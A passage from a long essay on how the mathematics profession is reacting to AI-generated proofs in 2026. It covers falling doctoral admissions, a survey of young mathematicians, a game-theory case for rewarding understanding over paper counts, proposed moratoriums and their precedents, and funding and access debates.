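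Undergraduates who try research face the same problem earlier. The summer programme in Duluth, Minnesota, has introduced students to research since the 1970s, using problems within a talented beginner's reach. According to *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026), the programme's organisers will encourage students to explain how their reasoning developed and which of their ideas came from AI. Advisers and visiting mathematicians will help students judge whether a conjecture suggested by AI is plausible. The organisers call these plans provisional because they expect the models to improve before the next summer.

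### Who will apply

No figures have been published yet on how many people applied to mathematics doctorates after the results of 2026. Doctoral admissions across all subjects have fallen, but the fall began too early for those results to have caused it, since most people applied around the end of 2025, months before a model solved a famous problem. 孙 (2026), in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*, a Chinese science newspaper article, cites a survey by the Association of American Universities in which 55 research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026 than a year before. LaChance (2026), in *Ph.D. Admissions Down 15% Over Past Year Amid Drop in International Applications*, reports that applications from American students rose by 3% while those from abroad fell by 21%.

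The best evidence about mathematicians is a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at about 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, which three MIT doctoral students released on 29 October. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 69.9% felt less likely to stay in academia than they had a few months earlier, and 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI. Only 8% had decided to change them. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, adds that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

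The respondents were volunteers, and unhappy people may have been more eager to answer. The main question asked only whether the chance of staying had risen or fallen, so a drop from 95% to 90% counts the same as giving up. The answers also came within weeks of OpenAI's October release. Still, the survey supports Tasmin's report of what students her age were telling her. It also found that 54% of those who described their use of AI had used it to prove particular results, the task that Koberda would most like beginners to do themselves, although more respondents disliked using it for research than liked it.

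An anonymous doctoral student explained in *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) why they would leave academia after finishing their degree. They were "heartbroken" because they thought the profession was turning into something they "did not sign up for", not because of job security or because AI might do better mathematics than they ever could. In a response that Proofs and Prompts (2026) also published, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged colleagues with permanent or potentially permanent jobs to read the letter, because many students think the same way. Better exams would do little for this student, who objects to the profession the exams would prepare them for.

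Students who do want to apply may find fewer places. In November Dartmouth College announced that it would admit no mathematics doctoral students for 2027–28 and would not read the applications it already had. The programme usually takes seven to nine people a year. The college's official reason is a review of the department. The department's professors learned of the decision on 6 November. One of them, who asked 孙 not to name him, pointed first to falling federal support for theoretical research and to the priorities of the college's managers. He also said that AI had challenged the traditional model of training, and that managers now ask why they should keep such a programme.

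He put the cost of one doctorate at $500,000 or more over five years. At that rate, five year-groups of eight students would cost about $4 million a year, a tempting saving for a college trying to cut $50 million from its spending. 孙 also says universities must plan for the cost of the stipends that graduate unions have been bargaining for. Organising, as Aougab advises, may therefore win better conditions for current students but also give administrators a reason to admit fewer new ones.

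D'Agostino, who earned her doctorate at Dartmouth, argues in *It Is a Small Math Program* (2026) that the field needs more programmes like Dartmouth's as AI changes mathematics. She values it for training people to understand, teach and communicate mathematics as well as do research, which is close to what the reformers want from every programme. Dartmouth has paused admissions and has not said when it will reopen. George Washington University also paused admissions to its mathematics doctorate this year, along with four other programmes, to protect funding for existing students, but it plans to offer fully funded places again for autumn 2027.

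## What stands in the way of restraint and of redesign

DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the MIT survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, reports that more than half of those who use AI in their research don't like using it. More than 60% pay for subscriptions themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT plan. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If so, each is reacting sensibly to what the others do, and none can end the race alone. This is an obstacle to both a moratorium and hiring reform, though reform has a better chance of overcoming it.

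### Two postdocs and one job

The numbers in this example are invented. Ana and Ben are postdocs competing for one job. The committee counts papers, and each candidate's chance of getting the job equals their share of the pair's combined papers. Without AI, each can write two papers a year and gain ten points of understanding. With AI, each can write six papers a year but gains only four points, because they leave much of the thinking to the model.

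If neither Ana nor Ben uses AI, each has a 50% chance. If only Ana uses it, she has six of the eight papers and a 75% chance. Ben can get back to 50% by using it too, but then each has lost six points of understanding, and referees have twelve papers to read instead of four.

Ana and Ben could promise each other not to use AI. But suppose Ana values the job as much as 40 points of understanding. Breaking the promise raises her chance of getting it by 25 percentage points, which is worth 10 points to her, and she loses 6 points of understanding. She is better off breaking the promise whether or not Ben keeps his, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It disappears if the job is worth less than 24 points, so a professor with a permanent post, who isn't competing for a job, can abstain without much difficulty.

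Now suppose the committee examines both candidates in person, and each candidate's chance equals their share of the total understanding the two have gained.

| | Ana's and Ben's chances if papers decide | Ana's and Ben's chances if understanding decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither uses AI | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Only Ana uses AI | 75% and 25% | 29% and 71% |
| Both use AI | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

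Under the second rule, Ana hurts her chances by letting a model write her papers. She doesn't need a promise from Ben, and the committee doesn't need to know who used what.

This is why the dissenters also support redesign. Tasmin argues that even mathematicians who care most about human proofs should want to reward explanation and teaching, because doing so "directly disincentivizes defection". Such rewards also work on people who reject her ethics, but they would not bring about the moratorium she wants. If Ana used AI as a tutor and gained twelve points instead of ten, the new rule would raise Ana's chance to 55%. Most reformers would be pleased with that, but Tasmin would accept it only reluctantly, since she considers learning from AI a morally grey area.

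The example also shows how many departments would have to change. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be considered for any job, and some departments examine candidates while the rest still count papers. With these numbers, she no longer gains by having a model write her papers once about 22% of jobs go to candidates chosen for their understanding. A moratorium has no such threshold, because the temptation to break it is just as strong when everyone else complies. Different invented numbers would change the 22% but not this difference between the two plans.

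The first department to examine candidates takes on extra work, and may hire someone whose publication list looks thin to the dean and to grant panels. Baker describes a similar difficulty with journals. He agrees with the emerging view that they should judge the mathematics regardless of how much of it came from AI, but he asks who will then judge the mathematician. Hiring committees have relied on the prestige of journals to do that.

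### How many mathematicians already use AI

Tara Abrishami of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The rise is consistent with another count, which found 11% for March to August as a whole. Both counts give minimum figures. In the anonymous MIT survey, 54% of those who described their use had asked AI to prove particular results.

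If the August acknowledgments were complete, a moratorium on AI proofs would have affected only about one paper in seventeen. The survey suggests the real share is much higher. A moratorium would have been easier to start in April, before many people depended on the models.

A moratorium would also make AI use harder to measure. Disclosing AI use now helps readers, but under a moratorium it would mean admitting a violation. Disclosures would fall whether or not people stopped using AI, so nobody could tell from them whether the ban was working.

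De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, shows how much work informal enforcement takes. He opened every new paper in two of arXiv's mathematics categories from 14 to 18 September and recorded what each disclosed about AI, partly so that he could write politely to authors about their responsibility to report their methods. One professor can do this for two categories in a week, but arXiv received more than 8,000 mathematics preprints that month.

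The dislike that so many users report is more encouraging for the dissenters. Someone who uses AI only to keep up would probably welcome a rule that bound everyone. But a ban would hurt those who use it because it helps them, like the mathematician in Johannesburg whose problem Claude solved in half an hour.

Tasmin says that people who might cooperate can't find each other unless they state their views in public. The Association for Human Mathematics helps by publishing its members' names. In early October, its *Members* listed 808 people, 532 of whom had promised not to use AI in their research. Two weeks later, Actu Alt Plus counted a quarter more members, and the proportion who had made the promise was still about two-thirds. These promises take effect at once, but the association could also invite promises that bind people only after, say, 5,000 others have signed. This would protect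 those who go first, but it would not stop anyone from quietly breaking the promise later.

### Scientists who did stop

Scientists sometimes hold back from dangerous research, as Tasmin points out. The best-known precedent for a deliberate pause comes from genetics. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked biologists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. The committee feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory.

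Biologists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The following year the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of this research, issued guidelines for everyone it funded. It relaxed them later, when the risks seemed smaller than Berg's committee had feared. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers similarly paused experiments that made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

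Few laboratories could do either kind of experiment, and their staff would have noticed if a colleague carried on. A mathematician could break a moratorium with a laptop and an AI subscription. The geneticists were also waiting for a specific event, a conference that Berg's committee had requested to settle the rules. Tasmin's moratorium would last until mathematicians agreed on their norms, and nobody has the authority to declare that they have agreed.

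The danger is also different. An escaped bacterium could have made the neighbours ill, so politicians and funders had good reason to enforce the rules. If AI damages the mathematical profession, the harm falls mostly on mathematicians, so outsiders have much less reason to care. Tasmin would answer that the AI industry endangers everyone, but that is a reason to restrain the industry, and stopping mathematicians from proving theorems would do so only indirectly. *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), an open letter to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, comes closer to what Berg's committee did. On 16 September, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members signed it.

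The people who agreed to the rules at Asilomar also ran many of the laboratories affected. Most of the famous AI proofs of 2026 came from companies, so mathematicians at a similar conference would be promising to give up something that mainly others were doing. The advisory group AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. This request resembles Asilomar more than the moratorium does, because it concerns a handful of organisations and one recognisable activity. But no funder backed it, and OpenAI published its results from a closed model a week later.

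Mathematicians have organized a collective refusal before. In January 2012 Gowers announced on his blog that he would no longer publish in Elsevier's journals, referee for them or edit them, largely because of the company's prices for libraries. Thousands of researchers signed a similar pledge. Within weeks Elsevier stopped supporting a US bill that would have prevented government agencies from requiring free access to the research they paid for. The boycott did not end mathematicians' dealings with Elsevier, but it showed that they could act together when the sacrifice was small and anyone could see who was keeping the pledge.

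Some of the promises that dissenters ask for are also easier to check. The Association for Human Mathematics asks members not to give AI companies "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". Colleagues would usually notice if someone took a job at one of these companies, but they would rarely notice a private conversation with a chatbot. A boycott of the companies is therefore more practical than a moratorium on using their products. Tasmin suggests other ways to put pressure on the companies, including keeping new papers out of their training data and demanding payment. She also lists deliberately publishing faulty mathematics to spoil the models, which would hurt mathematicians first because they rely on the same papers.

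### Access, cost and secrecy

Tasmin was most struck by the cost of OpenAI's ten August results, about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. That is $200 per result, the same as one month of the subscription that 17% of the surveyed students pay for. The Navier–Stokes proof used up to 10,000 agents and, according to Klainerman, "many millions of dollars' worth of computing". Even at $1 million, it would have cost 5,000 times as much as the average August result.

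Unequal access is a bigger problem than the cheap results suggest. Many departments could afford $200 a month per member. For a hypothetical department of 100, that comes to $240,000 a year, enough for at most two doctoral students by the Dartmouth professor's estimate of $100,000 or more each. But departments can't match the spending on Navier–Stokes, and they can't buy the companies' unreleased models at any price. One of those models produced the August results, and the $2,000 does not include the cost of developing it.

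Scientists with the right contacts sometimes get access anyway. The physicist Matt Strassler writes, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), that personal connections to AI companies are creating "haves and have-nots" in his field, which he thinks undoes decades of work to make physics more meritocratic. He also complains about a secretive, invitation-only meeting at a physics institute in Santa Barbara. Tasmin adds that the models are uneven, and one may prove a hard theorem and then write nonsense about an easy one. Two postdocs with the same subscription can therefore face very different competition, depending on their specialities.

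AGMAI has raised access with the companies. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who liked the group's September advice, summarised part of it on Mastodon: the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. This would be fairer, but it would not help Ana and Ben much, because if both get the same model for free and the committee still counts papers, they have equal chances but understand less. Equal access would also make a moratorium harder to keep, and Tasmin tells mathematicians to refuse free subscriptions.

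Commercial tools also create a dependence that is hard to reverse. A department that builds its courses and research around a company's model has to accept any later changes the company makes to its prices and conditions. Tasmin has a friend in software engineering who says he could not keep his job if he stopped using ChatGPT. She thinks mathematicians have far more freedom than people in most professions because they aren't under heavy pressure to make a profit. They may not keep that freedom for long if universities come to expect the output that AI makes possible.

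Confidentiality is a problem for groups too. If one of three co-authors pastes the draft into a personal account that allows training, the draft may be used for training however careful the other two are. The association asks its members to tell their collaborators about their commitments, and co-authors would benefit from agreeing on this before they start, whatever they think of AI.

### Budgets, calendars and values

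Mathematicians are trying to reorganise while their funding shrinks. In his March essay, Avigad noted that the US National Science Foundation had launched a new institute for computer reasoning in mathematics the previous autumn, even as the budgets of all its sister institutes were being cut. Reformers are asking departments to examine candidates at length, repair old papers and pay people to explain machine proofs, but shrinking departments don't have the staff time.

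Officials may also conclude that they need fewer mathematicians. Hofer (2026), in *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?*, recalls learning that Japan had joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, on condition that AI for mathematics be a priority. He was struck that somebody had to insist on this. He speculates that if the people who run such programmes believe AI can do all the mathematics, they will consult mathematicians only after the important decisions, and he says it hardly matters whether that belief is true.

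Universities also change slowly. Acknowledgments of AI rose sixfold in four months, while most departments hire once a year. A candidate who describes a problem in November may find it solved by February, and the Harvard summit report suggests that, for now, departments might accept research statements that omit future plans. The Leiden working group took eight months over its text and published it just as the first big results arrived. Some groups have written faster. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, is dated 27 November and already mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a week earlier. Brune and van Erven wrote it for discussion at a workshop on 4 December and expect to revise it afterwards.

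Even with more time, mathematicians might not agree. In *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI's Role in Research and Teaching*, Tang and Zhao (2026) interviewed a dozen people in one department, who disagreed about how far AI should go. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, suspects that such opinions depend partly on people's material circumstances. His questionnaire, which he says isn't a rigorous survey, asks respondents about their position in the profession and the economy as well as their views.

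Ana and a tenured professor could value understanding equally and still vote differently on a moratorium, because only Ana could lose her job. Better job security would reduce that kind of disagreement, but it would not settle the one between Gowers and the Fields medallists, who differ about what mathematics is for. Redesign has an advantage here too, because a committee can reward explanation without everyone agreeing that it is the main purpose of mathematics, whereas a moratorium would require people who mainly want answers to give them up.

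### The Harvard summit

In early August some of the best-known mathematicians met to discuss what would be left for people to do if AI surpassed them. They met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), where Daniel Litt is quoted as seeing a chance that "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". By the autumn mathematicians were holding such meetings themselves. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists 24 participants at a September meeting on doctoral training. The October summit divided its 32 participants into five working groups:

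- evaluating, producing and sharing research
- coordinated action
- open-source tools
- formal proof
- collaboration with AI companies

Harvard CMSA's October report makes ten main recommendations, and its most detailed advice is about credit. A mathematician who finds her own proof, or makes real progress towards one, should get recognition even if AI-generated work overlaps with hers. So should somebody who turns a verified machine proof of an important result into readable mathematics. The profession should stop placing most value on the first proof, especially when anyone could have got the argument from an AI tool with little effort. Applicants might submit explanatory videos or a statement about how they communicate mathematics, and letters of recommendation should mention a wider range of work. Large groups could list who did what in a paper, as laboratory scientists do. Where the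 roles aren't clear, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail, even if the proof has been checked in Lean.

Ana would do better under these rules, because her understanding would count even if Ben's model reached the result first. But a committee could add a video to the application and keep counting papers, and a model can help with the video too. Much of the effect depends on how many points the committee gives each item.

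The report is a compromise. The dissenters would welcome its ninth recommendation, to keep opportunities for work that doesn't depend on AI, but they oppose its sixth, to build lasting partnerships with industry. None of the ten recommendations is for a pause.

The summit's participants have some power within their own departments, though the summit itself has none over them. All five organisers of the October meeting had also been at the September one, whose 24 participants came from 13 universities, among them Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. These universities' departments are a small fraction of those that hire mathematicians, but others tend to copy them. Doctoral students elsewhere would notice if the 13 jointly announced new hiring criteria, but so far they have not announced any.

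### The Advisory Group

AGMAI can only give advice and publish it. Hairer says that nobody from a company takes part in the members' conversations, and that the members have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study provides their legal, technical and communications support. They are therefore free to criticise OpenAI. This is probably their strongest form of pressure, because OpenAI likes to mention the group's advice and would find open criticism awkward.

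AGMAI has less claim to speak for mathematicians in general. It says that "a clear plurality" of the more than 600 people who replied to its survey supported its recommendations, which may be less than a majority. All nine members are established researchers at institutions in Western Europe or the United States. The Association for Human Mathematics says it is run collectively by people at all career stages, and its working groups on teaching, hiring and journals can write policies for departments to adopt. Few people could belong to both, because the association's ban on consultation seems to rule out advising OpenAI.

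AGMAI's most successful recommendation has been that companies should pay for the work of understanding their results. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Its partners are OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The Chinese technology site 新智元 reports that the foundation will manage the grants, which will pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities (*1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”*, 2026).

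Anthropic and OpenAI each promised $5 million. Anthropic's pledge includes computing and access to Claude, its own product. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a response to the backlash against it. The companies may well be buying goodwill, but mathematicians can still use the money, and AGMAI's condition that an outside institution distribute it seems to have been met.

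The $15 million is small for the task. OpenAI's repository held 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals, so even if all the money went towards them, each would get about $21,000, which might pay a postdoc for a few months. The withdrawn papers show why the work needs experts. In one, 新智元 reports, the model used +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. With the sign corrected, a quantity that had to be zero for the proof to work was not zero, and a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied. Two other manuscripts used the same construction and were also withdrawn.

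### Shared tools

Grants for workshops leave mathematicians dependent on the companies' models. Klainerman proposes an academic consortium that would provide powerful AI tools with enforceable guarantees for unpublished ideas. A user who objects to a company's privacy policy can do little except leave, but a large group of universities could negotiate a contract that backs those guarantees with penalties and the right to inspect records.

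A consortium could buy access to a commercial model on better terms, or run a model on its own computers. Buying access would probably give mathematicians stronger tools. Running its own model would keep their drafts from the companies and avoid most of the dissenters' ethical objection. But that model would be weaker than the companies' proprietary models, and a member competing for a job would be tempted to use a stronger one.

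Tasmin's first essay suggested another use for shared tools by comparing them to a telescope. Astronomers apply for time on a large telescope, and a committee of astronomers decides which projects get it. A consortium could ration its largest computing runs this way, so that specialists have a say before it spends a large sum on their field's central problem. But it could not stop a company from working on the problem first.

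Public computing is further along, though not for mathematics in particular. New York State's Empire AI is a consortium of research institutions that share computing power, and the Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) invited researchers to apply for support in September. The Leiden working group had asked for public research laboratories in June, and Scientific American noted that independent funding can help mathematicians keep a say in how their field develops. A programme like Empire AI can give mathematicians computing time without letting a company choose their questions, but they still need a good model to run. No university or funder seems to have set up the consortium that Klainerman describes.
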